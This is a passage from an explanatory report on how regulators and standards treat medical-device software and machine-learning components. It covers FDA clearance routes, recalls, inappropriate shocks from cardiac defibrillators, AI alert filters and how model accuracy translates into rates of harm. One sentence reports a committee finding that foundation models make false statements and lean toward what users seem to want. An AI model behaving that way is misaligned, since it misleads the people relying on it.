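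Probabilities do appear in ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks, on which IEC 62304 relies. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. IEC notes that the company's own management is responsible for setting those criteria. One company might therefore write a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours into its risk file, while a competitor chooses a different limit or describes the likelihood in words. The ISO 14708 series adds requirements for the physical implant, such as resistance to electromagnetic interference.

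The rules for implant software therefore seem to require set processes and a weighing of benefit against risk, but no hourly failure rate. This may not make them laxer than the SIL table, since nobody can demonstrate the table's hourly figures for software, as Carrone conceded. The more serious worry is whether the process rules produce good processes. Five years after the standard first appeared, Fu quoted a US government research group that found an "almost complete lack of regard" for specifying requirements in medical device software, in contrast to aircraft software. Fu recommended that regulators specify outcomes, not technology, and collect statistics on software's role in medical devices.

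According to Fu, software failures accounted for 6% of US medical device recalls between 1983 and 1997 and 11.3% between 1999 and 2005. But manufacturers were putting software into far more devices over the same period, and by 2006 more than half of the devices on the US market involved software. The share of recalls due to software could therefore have risen this much even if the quality of the code had stayed the same.

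### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Few went through the kind of review a pacemaker does. According to the Congressional Research Service, most are Class II (moderate-risk) devices that reached the market through a 510(k) notification. For this, the maker shows that the device's intended use, technology and test performance are "substantially equivalent" to those of a device already on sale.

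This makes the performance standard relative. If an existing tool misses 8% of the bleeds on brain scans, a new tool that also misses 8% has a good case for clearance. The FDA would have faced the question of whether 8% is good enough when it reviewed the first tool of this kind, and it need not revisit it. A neural network that decided when to pace a heart would presumably need premarket approval along with the rest of the pacemaker. The 1,450 authorisations are therefore weak evidence about what the agency would demand of a learned component in that role.

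The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 it gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

Guidance on AI-enabled devices is still incomplete. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing them throughout their life, including advice on transparency and bias. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the head of the agency's device centre still planned to issue a final version. In one of its lists of planned guidance, the FDA puts the document on the B-list, which is for lower priorities. Even final guidance would contain recommendations, which manufacturers can depart from if they meet the law another way.

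IEC is also revising its software standard, IEC 62304, but slowly. The second edition would cover all health software, including fitness apps. The working group received almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and was preparing another draft in July 2026. The Johner Institute expects publication to slip to 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), an article from a software vendor, describes a plan to merge classes B and C, which would leave two levels of rigour instead of three.

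The draft explicitly includes software that uses machine learning. But the scope statement in *Medical device software*, a listing from the British standards body BSI, excludes data quality and the validation of an AI system's "emergent characteristics or functionality". A learned component's behaviour comes almost entirely from its data, so the new edition would regulate the program around the network and leave much of the network's behaviour to other documents.

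IEC 63450, a draft standard on testing medical devices that use machine learning, may be one of these. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 24 September 2026. Until a final version appears, a manufacturer can comply fully with the current IEC 62304 without having shown that its training data resemble its patients.

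### Recalls and clinical validation

Outcomes would test this system better than the wording of its rules. IntuitionLabs summarises a study in *JAMA Health Forum* that examined 950 AI-enabled devices and compared their recalls with the clinical validation their manufacturers had reported. Clinical validation here means testing a device on real patients or their data. The test can be retrospective, using stored records from past patients, or prospective, following new patients as they arrive, which is closer to actual use.

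Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. To give a sense of scale, if manufacturers recalled 4% of the validated devices, an odds ratio of 2.8 would correspond to about 10% of the others. (The 4% is invented.) The recalled devices also differed in how often they had problems:

| Reported clinical validation | Average recalls per recalled device |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
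| Retrospective | 1.9 |
| Prospective | 2.0 |

This association between validation and fewer recalls may not be causal. Manufacturers that run clinical tests are probably more careful in other ways, and some may have tested a device without reporting it. Prospective tests also did no better than retrospective ones. If validation prevented recalls by exposing faults early, prospective tests should have done better, because they are more realistic. This makes it more likely that validation is partly a sign of a careful manufacturer.

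IntuitionLabs also reports that design or software faults caused half of the recalls of AI-enabled devices, compared with 22% of the recalls among all devices cleared through 510(k). The difference could simply reflect what the products are made of. A program that reads scans has no battery or tubing that can fail, so most of its possible faults are in design or software.

Neither finding gives a failure rate. A recall also requires someone to notice a problem, and a learned component's mistakes can be hard to recognise. If a network and a doctor both miss a tumour, the patient's record may look like any other record of a late diagnosis.

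### Changing the software after release

Developers of consumer software can usually release an update whenever they like, and a faulty one can disrupt hospitals as well as consumers. In 2010, an update caused antivirus software to quarantine a core part of Windows as malicious code, and the affected computers restarted in an endless loop. Fu reports that this happened to 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at Upstate University Hospital in New York. A third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injury.

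The maker of an implant can't work this way, because a change to a device with premarket approval generally requires a supplement to that approval. The IEC considers maintenance as important as the original development, because many incidents in the field result from inappropriate updates and upgrades. These rules reduce the risk of a bad update but don't eliminate it, as the faulty ACCOLADE firmware update showed.

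When engineers change one rule in conventional firmware, they can work out which other parts depend on it and retest those, but retraining a neural network can change every parameter at once. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the 2020 paper that supplied the earlier formula for failures per demand, concludes that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because nobody can trace the effects in enough detail to retest only the affected parts.

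Delseny and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their white paper on certification by considering only models that finish learning before the system enters service. A frozen model stays the same while its failures accumulate, so a count of them describes one product. If the model kept learning in use, the count would cover a series of slightly different products.

US device law is designed for products that stay largely unchanged after FDA review, but developers of AI-enabled devices expect to retrain them. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future modifications and how it will assess them. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

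In a plan for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, the maker might say that it will retrain the network on images from two new brands of scanner. It would promise to test each new version on 2,000 scans kept apart from the training data, and to release that version only if the share of bleeds detected has not fallen. Hospitals would receive a notice with each release. The plan would not cover extending the tool to detect strokes, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA for that change.

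The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, adding a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA issued an updated version in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's reminder that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The maker proposes performance requirements for each plan and the FDA reviews them; the guidance does not set one level of performance for all devices.

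This is a reasonable way to catch a general decline, but it is much weaker against rare faults. If retraining introduces an error that affects one scan in 10,000, a test on 2,000 scans will probably not include one of them. The maker would have to find the fault after the device is in use, and regulators have not yet settled how to monitor AI-enabled devices. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for advice on how to measure the devices' real-world performance. Congress has since required the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them.

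### Cars, aircraft and the missing number

Outside medicine, the main standards contain failure rates but are poorly suited to learned components. The 2020 paper on safety concepts argues that functional-safety standards effectively prohibit safety requirements that allow for a probability of error. Under this reading, engineers can assign a failure rate to a capacitor but can't accept a pedestrian detector specified to find 99.99% of pedestrians. Software is supposed to meet its requirements every time, and the standards rely on disciplined development to achieve this.

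The same paper cites a table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as advice against using AI. But that entry concerns AI for correcting faults, where a system reconfigures itself while running, rather than a frozen network that labels camera images. The standard's drafters probably did not have such networks in mind, so the entry is unlikely to be a considered rejection of them.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as intended. The National Academies present ISO 21448 as a complement to ISO 26262. A learned component needs both, because the computer running it can fail, and the network can misread an unusual scene even when the computer works.

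Several newer documents address learned components directly, and they follow the pattern of the implant rules more than that of the SIL table:

- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and helps developers derive requirements for data, training and testing.
- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard itself contains no pass mark for performance.
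- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes methods and imposes no requirements.
- EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed the idea of learning assurance, which extends the discipline of aircraft software development to data and training.
- The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, without a general figure for either.

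The lack of a common reliability target for learned components is partly sensible, because a network that steers an aircraft shouldn't have the same target as one that adjusts a wheelchair's seat. According to National Academies guidance, acceptable risk depends on the use and has to be decided through discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. For many learned components that discussion has barely begun, so developers choose their own targets.

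### Who bears the loss

A service credit is a percentage of the fee, regardless of the harm. A business that pays $1,000 a month and receives a 10% credit gets $100 back, whether the outage cost it nothing or a full day's sales. Licences and service contracts usually exclude liability for other losses as far as the law allows. The EU is due to restrict these exclusions from December 2026, when revised product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. A company can then owe compensation for injury caused by a defective program, even if its licence excludes liability.

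Premarket approval gives implant makers considerable protection from liability in the United States. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker lead that had reached the market because it was substantially equivalent to older ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked a patient's state-law claims over a heart catheter that had burst, because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. Patients with an approved device can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, but a claim that the approved design was too dangerous will usually fail.

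Most AI-enabled devices reached the market through 510(k), so their makers' legal position is closer to that of the manufacturer in *Lohr*. The maker of a scan-reading network can therefore bring its product to market with less evidence than the maker of a pacemaker, but it has less protection if a patient sues. The threat of a lawsuit may partly make up for the lighter review. However, a patient would still have to show that the network's mistake was a defect, which is difficult when everyone accepts that such networks sometimes make mistakes.

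### The National Academies' judgement

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, mainly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and because they can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

The first reason is that training reduces the network's total error over all the examples, so a situation that hardly ever occurs has hardly any influence. If one image in 100,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at night, a detector that gets every such image wrong loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, and its developers may never notice the difference.

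The second reason is that average accuracy can hide poor performance in less common conditions. A detector that makes errors on 1% of daylight images and 20% of dusk images would still be about 98% accurate on a test set with 95% daylight images and 5% dusk images. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, who said that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high.

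The committee also doubts that testing before release can show that a learned component is safe. The component's specification is its set of training examples, and the network may learn a coincidence in them instead of the intended concept. If most of the pedestrians in the images are on zebra crossings, the network may partly learn to detect stripes. Developers can add a mechanism that recognises unfamiliar inputs, but it works only if the training data already vary in all the ways that matter. According to the National Academies, nobody can check before deployment whether the data meet that condition.

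These objections still apply to larger models. The committee acknowledges that foundation models, which have billions of parameters and learn from immense datasets, are versatile and could be useful in changing conditions. But their scale has made it "virtually impossible" to trace an output back to its causes. They also produce false statements and can lean towards what the user seems to want. The committee's evidence ends at the close of 2024, so it is out of date on what such models can do. Its concern about tracing errors is less likely to be outdated, because it does not depend on how capable the models are.

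The committee's most quotable comparison is less convincing than the reasons the committee gives. It compares the best image classifier's accuracy of 97.0% with a "common baseline" error rate of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Taken at face value, an error rate of 3% is 30 million times too high, and halving it every year would take about 25 years to reach the target.

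But the two numbers measure different things. The 97% is a share of images in a benchmark where mistakes include confusing one dog breed with another. It comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, and appears to count an image as correct if any of the network's five guesses is right. The first guess was right only about 84% of the time. The 10⁻⁹ has no unit in the comparison, but in aviation and IEC 61508 it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A car's detector processes many images a second, and most of its errors on single images do no harm.

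The baseline is also much stricter than most safety standards. The same report gives traffic lights as an example of SIL 1, which allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or 10,000 times the baseline. Even the ACCOLADE dual-chamber pacemakers would fall short, with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ therapy-compromising malfunctions per hour, or 15 times the baseline. The committee is probably right that current learned components don't meet safety-critical standards by themselves, but this comparison doesn't establish how large the gap is.

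The difference in design philosophy may explain more than the difference in numbers. Frueh also quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system works to achieve the required performance. Machine learning researchers try to build a model that generalises to every environment. A basic pacemaker, which mainly has to time heartbeats, is an extreme case of the first approach. A defibrillator also has to classify rhythms, which is much closer to what a learned component does.

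## Broken devices and wrong decisions in cardiac implants

Suppose a man with an ICD runs for a bus, his heart rate reaches 190 beats a minute, and the ICD gives him a shock. His cardiologist looks at the device's recording, recognises a normal rhythm for a man running, and raises the heart rate that triggers a shock. The ICD followed its settings, so the event won't appear in the manufacturer's malfunction tables.

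Cardiologists call this kind of decision error an inappropriate shock. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 patients who received an ICD at a Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020. They had treatment details for 26 patients who had a first inappropriate shock after the start of 2017. Doctors responded by reprogramming the device in 15 of these cases. ICDs can therefore have a low malfunction rate and still misread the heart much more often.

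### How a defibrillator decides to shock

Each heartbeat produces a small electrical wave as the upper chambers contract (the P wave), a large one as the lower chambers contract (the R wave), and another as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). To measure the rate of the lower chambers, the device should count only R waves. Oversensing means counting something else as a beat, such as a T wave, a signal from a chest muscle or noise from a damaged lead. Undersensing means missing a real beat.

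Oversensing can make a pacemaker withhold an impulse the patient needs, as the ACCOLADE devices sometimes did in Safety Mode. In an ICD, it can also trigger a shock. Undersensing makes a pacemaker deliver an unnecessary impulse, which is usually harmless. In an ICD, it can be fatal, because the device may miss the small, uneven waves of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm of the lower chambers that kills within minutes.

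Like a pacemaker, an ICD measures the time between successive beats. The physician divides the fast rates into zones. Intervals under 320 milliseconds (above about 188 beats a minute) might belong to the fibrillation zone, and intervals from 320 to 400 milliseconds to a zone for ventricular tachycardia, which is fast but more regular than fibrillation.

A counter then tracks how many recent intervals were short. One common setting requires 18 of the last 24 to be short, which takes between five and six seconds at 200 beats a minute. It allows six long intervals because the device is likely to miss some of the small waves of fibrillation. Insertable heart monitors, which record the rhythm but give no therapy, can use a stricter rule. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* describes a rule that requires 16 consecutive short intervals for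 ventricular tachycardia.

The ICD also applies discriminators, tests that distinguish harmless fast rhythms from lethal ones. Exercise raises the heart rate gradually, while ventricular tachycardia usually starts suddenly. Atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the upper chambers, makes the intervals between beats irregular. The device can compare the shape of each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. Manufacturers generally apply these tests only below a certain heart rate, since delaying treatment is most dangerous when the rhythm is fastest.

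If the rhythm still qualifies for treatment, the ICD may try a burst of rapid pacing, which can stop some tachycardias without pain. If pacing fails or isn't tried, the ICD charges its capacitors for several seconds, checks that the fast rhythm has continued, and delivers a shock.

An engineer can read all of these rules and check that the device follows them. But the rules use short intervals as a proxy for a lethal rhythm, and the two don't always occur together, so a device can follow every rule and still give a shock that a cardiologist would call wrong.

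### When a broken part causes the wrong decision

Some events involve both a broken device and a wrong decision. Yaminisharif, Soofizadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Generator and Lead-Related Complications of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, reviewed 255 patients in Tehran and found fractured leads in 17 of them, but generator faults that led to replacement in only 2. A fractured lead can produce electrical noise that a generator, working as built, counts as very fast heartbeats.

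Damaged insulation can have the same effect. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* (Zhang, Kriza and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 recall of leads in which the maker had confirmed 30 cases, among 13,500 implants, of inner insulation worn through under the shock electrodes. The wear caused oversensing and inappropriate therapy. If a doctor returns such a lead, the laboratory can record a lead malfunction, while a shock registry records an inappropriate shock. A cracked camera lens could likewise cause a pedestrian detector to make wrong decisions even if its software and computer were working properly.

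### How often ICDs shock the wrong rhythm

The rates vary widely with the device type, the patients and the settings. The studies cover conventional ICDs, which have a lead inside the heart, as well as subcutaneous ones like the EMBLEM and extravascular ones, whose lead sits behind the breastbone, outside the heart and veins.

The figures below for the MADIT II and EFFORTLESS trials come from a review, *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* gives the results of Pivotal, the main extravascular trial, and cites those of UNTOUCHED. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports on Enlighten, a post-approval registry of the same type of device. The last column is calculated from the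 longest follow-up in each row, assuming a constant rate, except for the Copenhagen figure, which Frodi and colleagues report directly.

| Study | Device and patients | Patients with an inappropriate shock | First such shocks per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT II | 719 patients with preventive ICDs | 13% at 2 years | 7.0 |
| EFFORTLESS | Subcutaneous | 8.7% at 1 year, 16.9% at 5 years | 3.7 |
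| UNTOUCHED | Subcutaneous, preventive, weak hearts | 3.1% at 1 year | 3.1 |
| Pivotal | Extravascular | 9.8% at 1 year, 17.5% at 3 years | 6.4 |
| Enlighten | Extravascular, with a newer algorithm | 7.1% at 1 year | 7.4 |
| Copenhagen | 2,998 patients with ICDs, preventive or after an arrhythmia | 2.7% over a median of 4.3 years | 0.49 |

The Copenhagen rate is much lower than the others, perhaps partly because clinicians had to enter each shock in the registry themselves. Frodi and colleagues acknowledge that some shocks may be missing. Even so, the Copenhagen rate is far above the malfunction rate. Hauser and colleagues counted therapy-compromising malfunctions in 0.13% of defibrillators implanted over a decade. Assuming those devices had been in use for four years on average, the rate was about 0.03 per 100 device-years. Inappropriate shocks in Copenhagen were then about 15 times as common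 as these malfunctions, and those in Enlighten about 220 times as common.

The Copenhagen figure converts to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ inappropriate shocks per hour and the Enlighten figure to 8.4 × 10⁻⁶. Numerically, the first rate falls in the SIL 2 band, the second in SIL 1, and the earlier estimate for therapy-compromising pacemaker malfunctions, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in SIL 3.

However, an inappropriate shock is not always a dangerous failure. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, another review, reports that patients in MADIT II who had one faced about twice the risk of death. It also cites a study in which repeated shocks due to atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis, but shocks due to lead failure were not. If the shocks themselves caused most of the harm, both groups should have fared worse. The underlying heart disease probably explains much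 of the doubled risk, although the shocks are still painful and often traumatic.

Programming makes a large difference to how often defibrillators give inappropriate shocks, but settings that prevent false alarms can also cause missed detections. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* found inappropriate shocks in 22% of patients. Doctors then raised the threshold for fibrillation, first to 220–230 beats a minute and later to 230–250, and made the devices wait longer before treating. Inappropriate shocks fell rapidly, and the study reports no loss of sensitivity to life-threatening rhythms.

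The evidence from Copenhagen is harder to interpret because the registry did not record how doctors had programmed the devices. Frodi and colleagues estimate one inappropriate shock over about four years for every 36 patients who received an ICD between 2010 and 2015, and one for every 86 later patients. Appropriate shocks also became rarer, from one for every 8 patients to one for every 15. The new programming guidelines of 2015 are an obvious explanation for the drop in inappropriate shocks, but better heart medication could have reduced both kinds. So could longer waiting times before a shock, since some dangerous rhythms stop by themselves.

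A similar problem arises with a new algorithm for the extravascular ICD. In the Pivotal trial, 51% of inappropriate-shock episodes occurred because the lead sat close to an upper chamber and the device counted P waves as beats of the lower chambers. The maker added an algorithm to recognise P waves. Replaying the trial's episodes through it predicted 29% fewer inappropriate shocks, and the rate in Enlighten was 28% lower. But most of that reduction must have had other causes, such as better placement of the lead or different patients. The share of patients with shocks from P waves fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, which accounts for 0.6 of the overall drop of 2.7 percentage points.

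All these rates cover shocks that the patient did not need. They leave out the opposite error, in which the ICD fails to treat a lethal rhythm. A conscious patient will report an unnecessary shock, but a death from untreated fibrillation may be attributed to the heart disease that led to the implant.

### Why errors on single beats say little about shocks

The 18-of-24 counter looks like extremely strong protection against misread intervals. Suppose that the ICD wrongly reads each normal interval as short with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability of exactly 18 errors in 24 intervals is the number of ways to choose the 18, multiplied by the probability of each:

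C(24,18) × 0.01¹⁸ × 0.99⁶ ≈ 134,596 × 10⁻³⁶ × 0.94 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³¹

Including the cases with 19 or more errors barely changes the result. The counter examines a new set of 24 intervals with every beat, or about 36 million times a year, so the expected number of false triggers is 5 × 10⁻²⁴ per patient-year. If a million patients had carried such a device since the beginning of the universe, the chance of one or more false triggers would be less than one in ten million.

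The lowest rate in the table, 0.49 per 100 patient-years, is about 10²¹ times higher, because errors in successive intervals are not independent. In the study of children, the causes of inappropriate shocks were fast rhythms from the upper chambers, a racing heart during exercise, T-wave oversensing, fractured leads, muscle signals, and air bubbles in newly implanted subcutaneous devices. Nearly all of these last for many beats, so a lead that produces noise during one interval will probably produce it during the next.

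Fast harmless rhythms are a slightly different case, because the ICD correctly measures their intervals as short. A count of 18 short intervals out of 24 is therefore expected, and the right decision depends on the discriminators. If they misclassify the rhythm, that one error applies to every beat.

The same arithmetic in reverse shows how little the average error rate matters. The Copenhagen rate is one inappropriate shock in about 204 patient-years, or 7.4 billion beats. If every such shock came from a burst of noise that corrupted 22 of 24 intervals, and the device made no other errors, its average error rate would be about 3 per billion intervals. The imaginary ICD with independent errors makes more than 3 million times as many errors, yet it practically never gives an inappropriate shock.

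A classifier that is 99.9% accurate per beat makes 100 errors a day at 100,000 beats a day, or 36,500 a year. An ICD with this classifier wouldn't deliver 100 wrong shocks a day, because one misread interval leaves the counter at 1 of 24. Even if a burst of errors fills the counter, the ICD charges for several seconds and then checks the rhythm again, and a short burst may be over by then. Some errors are also harmless, such as missing one beat of a normal rhythm. But if the day's 100 errors all come within one minute, they could easily be enough for a shock, even though the classifier's accuracy for the day is still 99.9%.

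Correlated errors often have causes that last long enough for someone to find them. The *Expert Consensus Statement* of the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society cites ECOST, a trial that compared remote monitoring with ordinary clinic visits. After 27 months, 5.0% of patients with remote monitoring had received an inappropriate shock, compared with 10.4% of those with ordinary visits. A clinic that receives a recording of lead noise or T-wave oversensing can reprogram the device or repair the lead before the counter next fills. Earlier warning would not help much if the errors were isolated accidents.

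### Learned models that filter alerts

Most of the machine-learning models now in use with cardiac implants run on a server, where they check recordings from insertable heart monitors. These monitors are about a third the size of an AAA battery, sit under the skin, and record suspicious rhythms. They raise many false alarms, and clinic staff have to review each one. A model can first remove the recordings that look like false alarms.

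Medtronic's version, AccuRhythm AI, is a set of convolutional neural networks, which look for local patterns in a signal. Its developers trained it on more than a million expert-labelled heart recordings, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*. Abbott has two deep networks, CARE-AF for atrial fibrillation and CARE-Pause for gaps between beats. The FDA cleared them in September 2025, according to Innolitics' *Assert-IQ* (2025), a consultancy's copy of the FDA summary. Implicity sells a filter that works with monitors from four makers, and the FDA (2026) cleared the filter's second version in July.

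| Filter | True episodes kept | False alerts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic, fast rhythms | Over 99% | 88.2% |
| Medtronic, pauses | Over 99% | 97.4% |
| Abbott CARE-AF | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Abbott CARE-Pause | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| Implicity, monitors with no AI filter from the maker | 94.3% | 75.6% |
| Implicity, monitors that already have one | 98.3% | 61.6% |

The first column covers only episodes that the monitor had already detected, so it leaves out anything the monitor missed. Companies also define a true episode differently, which makes the table a poor basis for ranking them. In the last two rows, Implicity's filter removed a smaller share of false alerts when another learned filter had gone first, probably because the first filter removes the easy cases and leaves those that are difficult for both models. The two rows come from different mixes of monitors, so they don't prove this,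 but the company did set a lower target in advance for alerts that had already been filtered (50% against 72%).

Results in a clinic can differ considerably from validation figures. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from 445 patients in Scotland in the year before and the year after four hospitals switched on Medtronic's filter. The number of alerts that staff had to review fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. However, the filter itself removed only 1,007 alerts, or 28.6% of those that would otherwise have arrived in the second year, and the rest of the fall had other causes.

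This share is lower than the validation figures partly because its denominator includes true alerts. Medtronic also built in rules that send an episode to the clinic, whatever the network's output, if the patient reported symptoms or if atrial fibrillation lasted over an hour. Alexander and colleagues did not assess patient outcomes, so the study can't show whether any of the 1,007 alerts mattered. They found that 7% of patients produced more than 90% of all alerts, so errors in such a system may well cluster by patient, not only by time.

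The sensitivity figures are less reassuring if the missed episodes are concentrated in a few patients. CARE-AF discards 2.7% of true episodes, but a patient with atrial fibrillation usually has several, and losing one seldom prevents a diagnosis. If the network consistently misread one unusual patient's heart, however, it could discard all of that patient's episodes. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, 39 patients had 522 episodes, and the filter kept every true detection. A group of 39 is too small to rule out a problem that affects one patient in 20.

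None of these filters can trigger or withhold therapy, because the monitors don't deliver any. A filter can delay a diagnosis if it wrongly hides a recording from the clinic. Abbott added its networks to the server without changing the implant's firmware. According to the FDA's clearance, Implicity's software is "not for use in life-supporting or life-sustaining systems".

### Learned models on the patient's body

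Power is one obstacle to putting a deep network inside an implant. Bulten, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Energy-Efficient and Low-Power Arrhythmia Detection for Wearable Devices*, identify power as a limit even for devices worn outside the body, and try to reduce its use with less exact multiplication circuits. *Low-power, Energy-efficient, Cardiologist-level Atrial Fibrillation Detection for Wearable Devices* (2025) describes a patch that runs a deep network on a small programmable chip. It detects atrial fibrillation with 95% accuracy, and the whole system draws 3.8 milliwatts, which allows just over three weeks of use. To last ten years at that power, an implant would need about 170 times as much energy. No pacemaker or ICD on the market yet seems to use a neural network to decide on therapy.

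A learned model can already trigger a shock from outside the body. The Jewel is a wearable defibrillator that sticks to the chest, for patients at risk of cardiac arrest who can't have or don't want an ICD. Its detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees fitted to data. The FDA gave the Jewel premarket approval in April 2025 (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2025).

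The detector labels each segment of several seconds as shockable or not. A set number of shockable segments in a row starts an alarm, and the patient can press a button to defer the shock. If the patient does nothing, the device analyses the rhythm further, waits another eight seconds and then shocks. The rules around the random forest serve much the same purpose as the counter in an ICD, and the button lets a conscious patient provide a check that an ICD lacks.

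For the final test of the detector, the maker used 701 recordings that it had collected separately from the training data, with only one from each person:

| Rhythm | Recordings | Correct | Lower 90% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 203 | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 53 | 100% | 95.1% |
| Normal rhythm | 135 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | 51 | 100% | 95.0% |
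| No heartbeat (a shock does not help) | 100 | 97.0% | 92.7% |

The remaining 159 recordings were of intermediate rhythms, for which the guidelines set no target.

These results met the American Heart Association's goals, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of wrong shocks. The test on normal rhythm is compatible with an error rate of 2% per segment. Assuming five-second segments, that would be about 346 errors among the 17,280 segments in a day. Those errors could cause a wrong shock every week or none at all, depending on how they cluster, and a test with one recording per person can't measure clustering.

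The clinical trial counted the shocks directly. Its target was fewer than 2 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months (24 per 100 patient-years), and its designers expected 0.37 (4.4 per 100 patient-years). The expected rate is within the range of the ICD trials, but the limit is more than three times the highest rate in the ICD table. A higher rate may be acceptable because most patients wear the device for only a few months, especially as many would otherwise have no defibrillator.

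### The fair comparison for learned perception

Cardiac implants have separate failure records for malfunctions and decision errors. The record of decision errors is the fair comparison for a pedestrian detector's mistakes. The malfunction rate is still the right comparison for the detector's computer, cameras and power supply.

The numerical gap is much smaller when only decision errors are compared, because ICDs give inappropriate shocks at rates between roughly 0.5 and 7 per 100 patient-years. But those shocks are false alarms, comparable to a car braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there. Failing to treat ventricular fibrillation is comparable to missing a real pedestrian. There is much less implant data on that error, although it is the most important part of the pacemaker standard for learned perception.

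## From a model's accuracy to a rate of dangerous failures

Testing a pedestrian detector gives a percentage, such as 99% of pedestrians found. The pacemaker figure calculated from the field record is a rate, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ therapy-compromising malfunctions per hour. To convert the detector's percentage into a rate of dangerous failures, a developer also needs to know how often the car depends on the detector and what happens after a miss, which the test results don't include.

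### The harm-rate equation

Let a demand be an encounter in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts. The expected rate of harm is then

λ_harm = d × m × (1 − c) × h

- d is the number of demands per hour.
- m is the probability that the learned component fails a demand.
- c is the probability that something else catches the failure, such as a separate braking system.
- h is the probability that an uncaught failure causes harm.

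The earlier formula for failures per demand, P > 1 − L/D, covered only d and m. The other two factors can change the requirement greatly.

Suppose that a car meets one demand an hour, that nothing else catches a miss, and that every uncaught miss injures someone. With d = 1, c = 0 and h = 1, the rate of harm is m. To match the pacemaker figure, m must be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one missed encounter in about 67 million. Adding an emergency braking system that catches 99.9% of the misses, with no improvement to the detector, raises the allowed m to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed encounter in about 67,000.

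The figure of one demand an hour is made up. A car in a busy city centre might face ten, which would make the allowed m ten times smaller. On the other hand, h is below 1 in practice, because some pedestrians jump back.

The multiplication is exact if engineers measure c on the encounters that the detector missed. They usually have too few misses for that, so they test the braking system on ordinary encounters and assume that it does just as well on the missed ones, which is the independence assumption. Suppose the system stops for 99.9% of all pedestrians but only 90% of those the detector misses, because both have trouble with dark clothing at night. The true c is then 0.9 and the allowed m is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times stricter than in the first calculation. Yearly averages cause a similar problem. Fog can raise m and lower c at the same time, so multiplying their averages gives a rate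 that is too low.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) calls c "diagnostic coverage" and defines it separately for each class of error. Software can often filter out false positives, for instance by checking whether a supposed pedestrian moves at a plausible speed. For some false negatives there may be no effective check, in which case c is zero and the detector has to meet the target alone.

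### Why test accuracy does not give m

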